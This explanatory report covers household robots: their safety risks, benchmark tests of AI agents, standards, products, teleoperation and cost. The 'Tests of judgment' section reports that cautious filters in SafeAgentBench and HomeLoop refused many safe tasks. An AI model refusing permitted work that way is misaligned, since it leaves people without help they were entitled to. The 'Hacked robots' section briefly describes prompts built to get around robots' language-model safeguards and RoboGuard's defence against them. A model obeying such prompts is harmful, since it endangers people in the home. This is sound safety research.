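Robots already work in pipes that people can't enter. *Your Full Guide to Robotic Infrastructure Inspection* (Singh, 2026) describes machines that examine pipelines, tunnels and bridges with cameras, depth sensors and ultrasonic probes, and measure the damage they find to guide repairs. *Soft Robot Navigates Complex Branching Pipelines* (Nandi, 2026) covers SPPIRO, a soft-bodied robot that senses its own shape as it moves through branching pipes.

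Like the robot vacuum, these machines succeed by avoiding the hard part. The pipe guides them, and they mainly have to move and look. They don't need to grip a nut, choose a washer or judge how much to tighten it. A camera pushed down a drain can help a plumber find a blockage, but the fault in a leaking trap is on the outside, in a joint that someone has to take apart.

### Who expects plumbers to keep their jobs

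Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped found deep learning, is the best-known source for the idea that plumbing is safe from AI. In a June 2025 interview, quoted in Business Standard's *Automation will replace white-collar jobs; manual trades safe*, he said it would be a long time before AI was as good as people at physical manipulation, so "a good bet would be to be a plumber." He also stressed that confident predictions about AI are hard to make (Legal Cheek, 2025).

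People often cite Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, for the same view, but his argument is about demand for workers during a construction boom from which his company profits. According to Fore (2025), he told Channel 4 News that building data centres would take hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Plumbers in Demand as AI Upends Job Market* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he predicted six-figure salaries for these workers and brushed off longer-term concerns. Bove (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s message to electricians and plumbers*, quotes him telling them in May, "This is your time." His argument gives no reason to think that plumbing will be difficult for robots, and NVIDIA itself develops models to control robots.

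Others are betting that robots can learn the trades. In October 2026 HUMXN, a company that collects training data, offered free plumbing, electrical work and other services in three cities, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. In exchange, homeowners let the workers wear recording equipment on the job. The offer shows that someone thinks such recordings are worth paying for, though HUMXN can profit from selling the data whether or not the robots ever work. Within the trade, Schwartz's *Are Robots Coming for the Trades?* (2026) answers "yes and no" and tells contractors to expect changes.

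HUMXN may be right that recordings are scarce. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of first-person video for training robots, has a category called "pipe wrapping and plumbing assembly", but the examples it lists show people wrapping pipes in plastic film and taking it off. Even footage of real repairs wouldn't show how hard to turn a nut, unless the equipment also recorded force.

On present evidence, Hinton's reason holds up better than Huang's, because the measured weaknesses are in robots' hands. But it supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. Language models can already do part of a plumber's thinking, so a resident with a phone may attempt repairs that once needed a plumber, long before a robot can loosen the nut.

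## Safety around people, pets and property

A robot strong enough to loosen a corroded nut could also crush a child's fingers. Household robots can hurt people and pets by falling on them, hitting them or trapping them in a joint. They can damage a home by dropping things, misusing appliances or leaving water running, and a hacker could make them cause any of these harms. Makers can reduce the physical dangers by making robots lighter, softer and weaker, but such robots can do less of the housework.

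### The energy of a fall

The most energy a standing robot can release by falling is its weight multiplied by the height of its centre of mass. For a 30 kg robot, about the weight of 1X's NEO, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, that is:

30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 265 joules

A falling robot releases somewhat less energy than it would if its centre of mass reached the floor. If it toppled stiffly, like a pole 1.8 metres tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second.

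The best-known limits for contact between robots and people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for factory arms that work beside people. The limits are set roughly where pain begins, well below the level of serious injury. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons when the robot presses steadily and 280 newtons in a brief blow. The specification models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, so a blow at the limit transfers about 1.6 joules (280² / (2 × 25,000)).

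| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Brief blow to the chest at the ISO/TS 15066 limit | 1.6 J |
| Arm with 3 kg of moving mass at 1 metre a second | 1.5 J |
| The same arm at 2 metres a second | 6 J |
| 2 kg pan falling from a 0.9-metre worktop | 18 J |
| 30 kg robot falling from a kneeling position, centre of mass at 0.45 metres | 132 J |
| 30 kg robot falling from standing | 265 J |
| 60 kg robot of the same height falling from standing | 530 J |

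A light humanoid falling from standing has about 170 times the energy of the chest limit. Most of that would usually go into the floor and the robot, but even a tenth would be 26 joules. In cadaver experiments, fracturing an adult skull took tens of joules, and a toddler's skull is weaker. A light humanoid that falls on a small child could therefore cause a serious head injury.

### What a gentler robot gives up

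Padding protects people much better from a moving robot arm than from a falling robot. An ideal layer of foam 5 centimetres thick, pushing back with a constant 280 newtons, would absorb 14 joules. That is enough to stop the faster arm in the table, but a full fall would need nearly a metre of foam. Padding also interferes with the robot's work, since thickly padded fingers do not fit inside a shirt sleeve.

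Without padding, the arm in the table can move at only about 1 metre a second if it is to stay within the chest limit, which is slower than people move their hands when they shake out a duvet. Low gear ratios like those in NEO's hands help, because a fast motor with a high gear ratio makes a limb act much heavier in a collision.

The risk of crushing depends more on the strength of a robot's motors than on its speed. A hand limited to 140 newtons can lift about 14 kg, which is enough for a full pan but not for a 20 kg suitcase. This limit does not protect a finger near a joint, because an arm that pushes with 140 newtons half a metre from its elbow squeezes with about 1,400 newtons at 5 centimetres from it. Covers that keep fingers out of the gap at the joint therefore matter as much as weak motors.

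Low weight also limits what a robot can do. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 30 kg robot starts to slide when it pushes or pulls sideways with about 150 newtons, so it would struggle to drag a heavy sofa away from the wall.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power, and brakes hold the joints in place. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture, 1,000 times a second in Figure's Helix 02. If someone presses a button that cuts the power to a standing humanoid, it will probably collapse within a second or two and may fall on that person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for robots that, in its words, "could become unstable in the absence of power".

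A safer way for the robot to stop is to freeze its arms while it keeps balancing, sit or kneel, and then switch off its motors. Kneeling halves the energy of any later fall, but it takes a few seconds, and a person with a finger trapped in the elbow needs the arm to open at once. The procedure also relies on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed, so that software should run separately from the program that does the chores. The robot has to sit down before its battery runs out.

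A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright without power, which makes the emergency stop much simpler, but it can still tip over. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language-model agents on simulated robots and used other models to label what went wrong in each failure. Loss of balance was the most common problem for mobile robots with arms, most of which were doing household chores. It occurred in about 26 percent of their failures and about 32 percent of humanoids' failures, though the humanoid figure includes failures of gait.

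In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra spent 62 minutes putting two plates on a table, then tipped the robot over against the kitchen island on the way to the fridge. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 had a robot pick up two sheets of plywood, then drove it backwards and sideways without checking the cameras, and the robot hit a kerb and fell. A commercial robot would probably have a base controller that refuses such movements, but wheels alone do not keep a robot upright when it has a heavy load or an obstacle behind it.

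### The dispute at Figure

An emergency stop is also at issue in a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he says he warned executives that the robots could "fracture a human skull" and that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct written complaints. He also claims that the company dismissed safety proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

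The complaint describes impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. Futurism reports that, according to Gruendel, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The newsletter writer Pascal summarises further allegations that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door next to an employee in July 2025, and that the company cancelled the certification of an emergency stop.

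Figure denies the claims, says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and intends to contest the suit, according to AllMind. The test results are one side's account in a lawsuit, and they concern an older model than the Figure 03 that worked in the rented homes. A robot moving at full speed also hits much harder than one folding towels. The allegation about the refrigerator door is therefore more important, because it suggests that a fault could make a robot strike hard when nobody had asked it to move fast.

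### Hot oil, fire and water

A robot that never falls or hits anyone can still drop what it is carrying, as HexaShell's simulated robot often did, and spilled hot oil can burn someone badly. Contact-force limits don't protect against knives, which cut at forces far below those limits. A maker could prevent its robot from carrying hot pans and knives, but the robot then couldn't do most of the cooking, which is the largest part of the housework.

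Cooking is the leading cause of fires in American homes, as ElMallah and colleagues note. In their simulation, an unattended pan of oil catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds. A robot that cooked once a day and turned off the stove 99 percent of the time would leave it on three or four times a year. A timer that cuts the stove's power would catch this mistake without relying on the robot's judgment, but it would not stop the robot from putting a metal dish in the microwave.

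ElMallah and colleagues cite 1.5 insurance claims a year for water and freezing damage per 100 insured homes, or about one claim for every 24,000 days that a home is insured. A robot that caused one such claim in every 24,000 days of use would double the risk. To show with 95 percent confidence that its robot causes fewer claims than that, a company would need about 73,000 days of use without causing a flood, which would take about ten weeks with robots in 1,000 homes. The damage can also grow quickly, since the burst supply hose in the simulation releases 40 litres a minute.

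### Tests of judgment

Many of these accidents would start with a bad decision rather than a mechanical fault. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that controls a robot by writing code would obey a simple safety rule. Each of the 32 simulated tasks included an obstacle, such as a wine bottle or a mug, that the robot must not touch. The obstacle stood either beside the object the robot had to pick up or on the natural route to its destination. The researchers ran each task ten times and counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved more than a millimetre.

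| Controller | Completed the task | Left the obstacle alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with ordinary robot tools | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| AEGIS, a safety filter on the learned policy π0.5 | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% |

With ordinary tools, GPT-6 Astra hit the obstacle about two times in three, although it had recognised it and, in its reasoning, repeated the rule to avoid it. Xu and colleagues found that it took the shortest route, did not plan a new one when the first became blocked, and did not account for the obstacle while grasping. They also suggest that the rule loses influence as the conversation grows, because it appears near the start and tens of thousands of words and image fragments may follow.

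SafeHarness moves the collision check from the language model to a separate program, which draws a box around the obstacle and tests every proposed route against it, allowing for the size of the gripper and anything it holds. The arm does not move until a route passes. Near the target, the system approaches from the side farthest from the obstacle. In this test, both safety and task completion improved.

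The remaining error rate, about one collision in 12 attempts, is still high for a home. The measure is strict, since nudging a book counts the same as smashing a bottle. But the obstacles stood still, whereas a cat could move while the robot's agent is reasoning, which can take minutes for agents of this kind. More training data may not replace such checks. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which ten times as many collision-free demonstrations lowered the collision rate of learned policies by less than three percentage points.

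Knowing when to refuse a request is a separate skill, which the safety part of the Embodied First Exam tests with 72 tasks. The tasks mix requests that would cause harm if carried out literally with harmless requests of the same kind, and the agent has to refuse the harmful ones and complete the others. Some hazards are hidden or appear only during the task. A program judges the agent by what happens in the simulation, not by what it says.

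The eight agents failed at least 73 percent of their attempts at the 50 hardest tasks. This figure overstates the danger, because the 50 tasks exclude tasks that a weaker model had solved, and nearly half of the failures came from control problems, such as a poor grasp. In about one in eight failures, though, the agent had met every goal at some point, and most of those attempts broke a safety rule. GPT-6 Astra failed 13 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon passed, so the best model at controlling robots is not always the safest.

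The three strongest agents did better in ManiGuard, a group of 30 tasks whose instructions state the safety rules. They passed at least 60 percent of their attempts at the seven tasks rated hard in the exam. In one ManiGuard task, the robot had to shut a glass jar, which had a hinged lid, and then move it to a target position. Claude Opus 5.5 lifted the jar a centimetre to test its grip before moving it, while GPT-6 Astra knocked the jar over.

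*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) found a similar gap in an earlier test of 13 language models on 942 scenarios. The models often rejected clearly unsafe commands but struggled to anticipate subtler risks. IS-Bench, another earlier test, covers hazards that the agent's own actions create during chores. GPT-4o completed 81.3 percent of its tasks, but only 33.8 percent safely. GPT-4o is now very old, and current models would probably do better.

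Making a model more cautious can also make it interfere with safe activities. In SafeAgentBench, a filter that stopped unsafe steps also refused many safe tasks, and the models in HomeLoop intervened wrongly more than twice as often as they failed to intervene. A resident whose robot keeps turning off the stove while dinner is cooking will want to disable the safeguard.

### Hacked robots

Every robot with a remote operator has its cameras and motors connected to the internet, which raises privacy and safety concerns. In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted insults through the speakers. One in Los Angeles chased a dog around its owner's home.

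Humanoids have had similar flaws. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the Bluetooth set-up of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within radio range could gain full control of the robot's computer, and an infected robot could spread the attack to others nearby. A hacked humanoid could do more harm than a hacked vacuum cleaner because it has hands that could unlock the front door or turn on the stove.

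An attacker can also try to make the robot do harm with prompts designed to get around its language model's safeguards. ElMallah and colleagues describe RoboGuard, which checks each plan against safety rules before the robot acts. It cut the share of unsafe plans under such prompts from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. If the attacker controls the computer that runs the check, RoboGuard does not help, but weak motors and low weight still help because nobody can change them over the internet.

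### Standards and law

The main international safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. ISO registered the final draft of a new edition on 24 July 2025, and in June 2026 it was still in the approval phase. According to ISO's summary, the new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, and will base its safety requirements on the conditions for physical contact with people.

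Other robot safety standards do not cover homes. ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, excludes consumer products (ISO, 2025). ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that balance actively, covers only industrial sites and refers makers of household robots to ISO 13482. According to its proposal, published by the British trade association MTA, actively balancing robots were already at work without an ISO safety standard for them. The standard was a working draft in June 2025 and had reached the next stage, a committee draft, a year later.

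BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use*, dated 23 January 2026, is the British draft of an international safety standard for household robots. The final standard will need to specify which contact limits apply. Failure First, a blog on robot safety, objects that the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on an arm bolted to a table, while a walking robot can approach a person from any direction.

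The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires makers to protect safety functions against tampering and to have an outside body assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-learning software. It excludes some household appliances covered by other EU laws, so a robot's legal treatment may depend on how it is classified. *naSRPS EN ISO 13482*, the entry for the new ISO 13482 from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists the regulation among the related laws.

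The United States has no equivalent requirement for approval before sale. Its standard for mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08, is voluntary and applies to industrial sites. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a new part of the standard for 2026 on the responsibilities of businesses that use the robots. Under consumer-product law, the government can seek a recall once a product on the market proves hazardous. An American household that buys a humanoid now therefore relies mainly on the maker's own testing, and an injury may be the first public evidence of a dangerous fault.

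## Robots on sale, their remote operators and their cost

As of December 2026, American households can reserve several robots whose makers promise help with general housework, but will probably have to wait for most of them. The best known is NEO, a light humanoid from 1X. Remote operators will do much of NEO's harder work at first, so the robot's cost depends on their wages as well as its hardware.

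### NEO's orders and deliveries

1X opened orders for its NEO home robot on 28 October 2025. It offered "Early Access" for $20,000, with priority delivery in 2026, or a subscription at $499 a month that would ship later (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). The subscription runs for at least six months, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. 1X promised to deliver mainly to the United States at first, and to other countries from 2027.

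1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers reserved 10,000 robots, a full year's production, in five days. Each reservation requires a deposit of only $200 on a $20,000 robot, so the orders show that many people are interested but not how many will pay the full price.

The company builds NEO in Hayward, California, with more than 200 staff. It puts its capacity at up to 10,000 robots a year, including a second plant that was due to open later in 2026, and aims for more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. By 30 April 2026 the factory had made 17,000 motors. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists about 75 powered joints per robot. If each joint has its own motor, those motors are enough for about 230 robots.

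1X gave the first NEO robots off the line to its own staff, who test them at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the company planned to reach private customers by the end of the year. Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November, and by early December there seemed to be no published report of a private customer receiving one.

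From its first day in a home, NEO will be able to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. The closest category to these tasks in the time-use survey, putting away food and household items, takes up only 0.2 of the nine hours the average American spends on housework each week.

1X (2026), which makes NEO, claimed in January that a new world model lets the robot turn any request into a skill, even with objects it has never encountered. In July, Vargas (2026) admired NEO's new hands in *Home robots can already walk* but wrote that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

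### The other robots

Most of NEO's rivals are further from reaching private homes. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, describes Voxel, a two-legged robot from the New York start-up Tuesday Labs. The company takes refundable $200 deposits, as 1X did, but Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the cheapest machine, from a San Francisco start-up. Its owners train it themselves, so it suits hobbyists and developers better than people who want less work.

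| Robot | Price | Status in early December 2026 | Chores promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | First private deliveries promised for 2026 | Opening doors, fetching, turning off lights; others with an operator |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | $20,000 (projected) | Deposits open, deliveries in 2028 or later | Tidying, fetching, watering plants |
| Tesla Optimus | Not announced | No orders yet, homes promised in about a year | Not specified |
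| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | Listed for sale | Not specified |
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Batch of 100 planned for autumn 2026 | Whatever the owner teaches it |
| Weave Isaac 0 | About $8,000 | In customers' homes since February 2026 | Folding laundry, with remote help |

Of the six robots, only Isaac 0 has clearly reached customers' homes to do a chore. It is stationary and does only laundry.

Tesla has changed its account of who will get Optimus first. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October chief executive Elon Musk promised robots to outside companies around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. Musk said Tesla first had to solve problems with the hands, the AI and durability, including making sure a robot does not wear out after a month of use. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern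 Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that on 3 December he told shareholders Optimus could reach consumers' homes in roughly a year. If both statements hold, homes will get the robot at about the same time as factories, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to start in industry.

Figure has published the best results from unfamiliar homes, and its founder, Brett Adcock, now promises robots that can work for hours in homes they have never seen, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure does not seem to have published a price or delivery date for households. Sunday Robotics, which won a medal for rolling socks, announced a wheeled home robot called Memo in November 2025 and said that trials with a small group of families would start in late 2026.

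Chinese makers sell far more humanoids than anyone else, but mostly to customers other than households. Makers worldwide shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous count. AgiBot had the largest share, at 28.8 percent. HumanoidMegaHub, which reports these Counterpoint Research figures, attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and other public venues.

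A shipped robot may also do little work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide last year. He put the number actually working in the low thousands and said buyers had wanted most of the others for entertainment.

Unitree's H2 is the easiest humanoid for a household to buy, but at 70 kg it weighs more than twice as much as NEO and would hit a person much harder if it fell. A promotional video for a newer version, the H2-X, shows it lifting a car off a trapped victim. *Media Monitor* points out that the video doesn't show whether an operator was steering the robot.

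### A remote session

When NEO cannot do a chore, its owner opens an app, names the task and picks a time. At that time, an operator employed by 1X connects to the robot and does the chore, such as loading the dishwasher or folding shirts. The operator sees through the robot's cameras in a virtual-reality headset, and the robot's arms and hands follow the operator's own. According to Sacra, the operators also wear haptic gloves, which press on the fingers to imitate touch.

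1X keeps recordings from the homes where its robots will work, fine-tunes its models on them and sends the improved software back to the robots. The Russian magazine Computerra describes this arrangement in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) and notes that the owner pays for the robot, provides a home to train it in and helps finance the data for later models.

The data could become very valuable. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would record 520,000 hours in a year, about a thousand times what Figure used to train the original Helix and nearly twice Generalist AI's whole collection. Those bookings would require 250 full-time operators. Doing all nine weekly hours for the same number of homes would require more than 2,200, even if a robot worked as fast as a person.

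Reviewers found that NEO depended heavily on its operators. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot around its launch, an operator controlled it as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge. Computerra reports that the robot did almost nothing on its own. On the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, it could not pick an object up off the floor and struggled with its balance, so a person had to finish the tasks. A remote operator can't easily keep a robot balanced, because balancing requires corrections many times a second.

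Stern's visit took place more than a year ago, and NEO has had new hands and new software since. Both reviews are still useful because they show how the robot performs with a skilled person controlling it. The operator made up for the robot's lack of judgment, but its body still limited what it could do.

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that remote operators would do a large part of the work at first, and that early buyers would have to accept an employee seeing them and their home through the cameras. He argued that the company cannot improve the product without its customers' data.

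### What the privacy terms cover

1X lets an operator connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during a session. The owner can also bar the robot from chosen rooms and have it blur the people it sees, according to The Robot Report.

These protections are useful but incomplete. The owner gives permission for everybody in the house, including visitors who have never heard of 1X and children who can't consent. The light helps only people who can see it and know what it means.

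A no-go zone makes the robot less useful, because people are most likely to want privacy in bedrooms and bathrooms, where it would otherwise make beds and scrub floors. The zone also limits only where the robot stands, so its camera could still see into a bedroom from the hall if the door were open.

Blurring hides a face but not a letter on the table, a box of medicine or a laptop screen. The operator also still has to see enough to avoid hitting anybody. If the robot blurs the video before sending it, neither the operator nor 1X sees the face, but if 1X blurs it on its own computers, the household has to trust the company with the original video.

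The recordings remain after the session ends. An owner can prevent new ones by declining further sessions, but the effect of old recordings is hard to remove from a model already trained on them. A family should therefore ask how long the company keeps the videos, who else can see them, and whether it deletes them on request.

### Distance and delay

An operator in another country costs less but reacts later. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal needs at least 5 milliseconds to reach an operator 500 kilometres away and return. The round trip between California and the Philippines is about 22,000 kilometres and takes at least 110 milliseconds. Real routes are longer than the straight line, and the camera, video compression and headset add further delay.

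If the total delay is 200 milliseconds, a robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels 10 centimetres, more than the width of a wine glass, before the operator can respond to what they have seen. Operators usually deal with a long delay by moving a little, waiting to see the result and then moving again, which is safe but slow.

Even with haptic gloves, this delay means the operator would feel a glass slip only once it was already falling. The robot's own software therefore has to handle grip and balance, while the operator chooses where the hands go. NEO carries a powerful computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Thor, so it can run such controls without a connection.

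A connection can also fail completely. If the Wi-Fi drops while the robot is carrying a hot pan, the robot has to put the pan down safely without an operator's help. For anyone buying a robot that depends on remote operators, a demonstration of this matters more than a demonstration of shirt folding.

### Hours needed to break even

NEO's $499 monthly subscription costs $5,988 a year. The median American maid or housekeeping cleaner earned about $17 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that wage, $5,988 pays for about 352 hours of cleaning, so NEO has to replace about 6.8 hours of human housework a week to match a cleaner on cost.

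The wage is the lowest reasonable comparison, since an agency also charges households for travel, insurance and profit. At $30 an hour, the starting price for robot cleaning visits, the subscription breaks even at 3.8 hours a week.

The owner also spends time booking sessions, clearing the floor, checking the results, redoing failed chores and lifting the 30 kg robot if it falls. If this takes 15 minutes for every hour of housework the robot replaces, the robot saves only 45 minutes, and it has to replace 9.0 hours of housework a week to break even, instead of 6.8. Nine hours is all the housework an average person does in a week, including cooking. If the owner spends 30 minutes per hour replaced, the robot has to replace 13.5 hours a week.

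The $20,000 purchase price equals 40 months of subscription, so buying looks cheaper for longer use. Whether it is depends on how long the robot lasts and how much repairs cost, and neither is known because the robot has barely reached its first homes. The table includes an assumed 10 percent of the price each year for repairs and battery replacements.

| Way of paying | Cost per year | Break-even, no supervision | Break-even, 15 minutes of supervision per hour |
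|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $5,988 | 6.8 hours a week | 9.0 hours a week |
| Purchase, lasts 5 years, no repairs | $4,000 | 4.5 hours a week | 6.0 hours a week |
| Purchase, lasts 5 years, with repairs | $6,000 | 6.8 hours a week | 9.1 hours a week |
| Purchase, lasts 3 years, with repairs | $8,667 | 9.8 hours a week | 13.1 hours a week |

With these repairs included, five years of ownership costs almost exactly the same as five years of subscription. A buyer who expects the technology to improve quickly is probably better off renting, because a robot from 2026 may be very outdated by 2029.

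Battery wear is easier to estimate than repairs. NEO's battery stores 842 watt-hours and lasts about four hours, so the robot draws about 210 watts. If it works five times more slowly than a person, in the middle of Rivière and Denain's range of three to ten, it has to run for 34 hours a week to replace 6.8 hours of human work. That takes 8.5 full charges a week, or about 440 a year, so a battery that lasts 1,000 charges would need replacing after a little over two years. Electricity adds little to the cost, since the robot would use about 370 kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly $70 worth at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

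A robot that works alone can easily fit these 34 hours into a 168-hour week. If an operator has to steer it throughout, somebody has to pay for 34 hours of work to save the owner 6.8 hours.

### One operator, several robots

Remote operation becomes affordable only when one person can look after several robots. If a robot takes *k* times as long as a cleaner and one operator oversees *N* robots at once, the operator's wages for each hour of cleaner's work are:

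cost = wage × *k* / *N*

If operators earn the same $17 as cleaners, the cost works out as follows.

| Robots per operator | Help each robot can get in an hour | Robot 3 times slower | Robot 5 times slower | Robot 10 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | $51 | $85 | $170 |
| 3 | 20 minutes | $17 | $28 | $57 |
| 5 | 12 minutes | $10 | $17 | $34 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | $5 | $9 | $17 |
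| 30 | 2 minutes | $1.70 | $2.80 | $5.70 |

The operator costs as much as the cleaner when *N* equals *k*. Robots that are five times slower than a person therefore save labour only if one operator can oversee more than five of them, even before counting the price of the robots. Doubling a robot's speed helps as much as doubling the number each operator can oversee. Hiring an operator abroad at a third of the wage cuts labour cost as much as tripling *N*, but lengthens the control delay.

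How often robots need help limits how many one operator can cover. Ultra's packing robots seem to have needed a person about 3.6 percent of the time. At that rate, one operator could cover 27 robots, but only if no two ever needed help at once. With 20 robots, the operator would already be helping another robot about half the time when one got stuck (1 − 0.964¹⁹ ≈ 0.50). With five robots, this would happen about 14 percent of the time.

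A warehouse robot can safely stand still while it waits for a remote operator, but a robot at a stove may need help within seconds. Companies will therefore need spare operators for dangerous chores, which are also the chores customers most want a person to control. Demand will also peak after dinner, when many households will want their kitchens cleaned.

The subscription leaves little money for operators. Suppose NEO costs 1X $20,000 to build and deliver and lasts five years, or $4,000 a year. That leaves $1,988 of a year's subscription, enough to pay an operator $17 an hour for 2.2 hours a week. If a remotely controlled robot takes three times as long as a person, it will do about 45 minutes' worth of a cleaner's work. On these assumptions, 1X can afford to have operators do an occasional chore but not to run a remote cleaning service, so it has to automate the chores or raise the price.

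A language model could replace the human operator, but it would not currently be cheaper for difficult work. On Playground's hardest tests, the best agent cost $115 per completed task, the same as one week's subscription.

### What the robots cost to make

Makers of household robots don't seem to publish what their parts cost, so neither the cost nor its trend is known precisely. A robot's price is a rough upper limit on its cost if the company doesn't sell at a loss. On that assumption, NEO's 75 joints cost less than $267 each on average, because its $20,000 price also has to cover the battery, computer, sensors, assembly and delivery. 1X makes its own motors and claims that this gives it the cheapest hardware, but it gives no figure.

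Industrial humanoids have been far more expensive. Agility Robotics has an order for 1,000 of its Digit warehouse robots worth $300 million. That is $300,000 each, or fifteen times NEO's price, though the customer is a related company and the sum may include services. Nexithon Technologies also reports that Agility took in only $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. Most of the price difference between NEO and Digit probably reflects how the robots will be used and who is buying them, so it doesn't show that parts have become fifteen times cheaper.

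Shortages may keep parts expensive. Tesla's Optimus uses harmonic reducers, compact gears that slow a motor down with almost no play. A million robots would need 14 million of them, about six times the world's current output, according to 量子位's *特斯拉机器人明年交付* (2026). At that output, the world's factories could equip about 170,000 robots a year if they supplied only Tesla. Musk told shareholders that Tesla is inventing new ways to make the gears, and that mass production is 10 to 100 times harder than designing a prototype. Tesla has to design most of Optimus's parts from scratch, so it can't rely on suppliers that have already brought their costs down.

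Cheaper hardware would help households only modestly as long as people operate the robots remotely. If 1X could build NEO for $10,000 instead of $20,000, the subscription would cover 4.5 hours of operator time a week instead of 2.2. In the extra time, a robot three times slower than a cleaner would do about as much housework as the cleaner does in 45 minutes.

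## Forecasts and what they rest on

Figure's founder hopes to have a humanoid doing hours of chores in any home by next spring, while the co-founder of another humanoid company expects to wait until the 2040s or 2050s. These forecasts are closer than they look because forecasters are not all describing the same kind of machine.

### What the optimists expect

Brett Adcock of Figure said in 2025 that useful work in the home was "single-digit years away", according to a news brief from OODA Loop. In a podcast published on 16 November 2026, he said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", but stressed that he could not promise it, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. That would mean by about May 2027. He said sales would follow only once Figure had proved the robot safe and reliable.

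Adcock is betting that more data and computing power will make one model good at almost any physical job. Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reports that he calls Figure's newest model "baby AGI", and that Index now supplies 81 minutes of video a second, up from the 30 Figure reported earlier. At the new rate, Index would reach Goldberg's yardstick of 100,000 years in about 20 years instead of 55. The extra computing power may come too late for Adcock's date, since Figure plans to start receiving a large supply of chips from the cloud company Nscale in the second half of 2027.

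Other companies are making a similar bet with different data. Epoch AI points out that last decade, adapting a broadly trained language model began to work better than training a new one for each task. It sees early signs of the same change in robotics, because every leading company working on household chores now starts from a pretrained model. This is good evidence about how to build a household robot but much weaker evidence about when one will be dependable, because a robot can improve a great deal on its predecessor and still fail half the time.

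1X has a more modest plan to put NEO into private homes during 2026, with remote operators doing the harder chores. Elon Musk has forecast that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, but he did not specify which chores it would do or how much help it would need. Optimus would go to industrial customers first and to homes as production grows, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

A few forecasts go further. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA claimed in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability within the year, according to *Media Monitor*. The head of Neura Robotics, a German robot maker, predicts that robots will take over every physical task within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*.

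### What the sceptics expect

Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded Agility Robotics, said on 7 December 2026 that it would be "twenty, thirty years before robots are doing your chores in your house." He told a panel that simulations can't capture every physical interaction, and that insurers and regulators will need time to accept robots that touch people (Shao, 2026, *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*). Agility is starting with easier work, such as lifting bins onto high warehouse shelves. Hurst has a commercial reason to recommend starting there, though a company that sells humanoids would also gain from more excitement about them.

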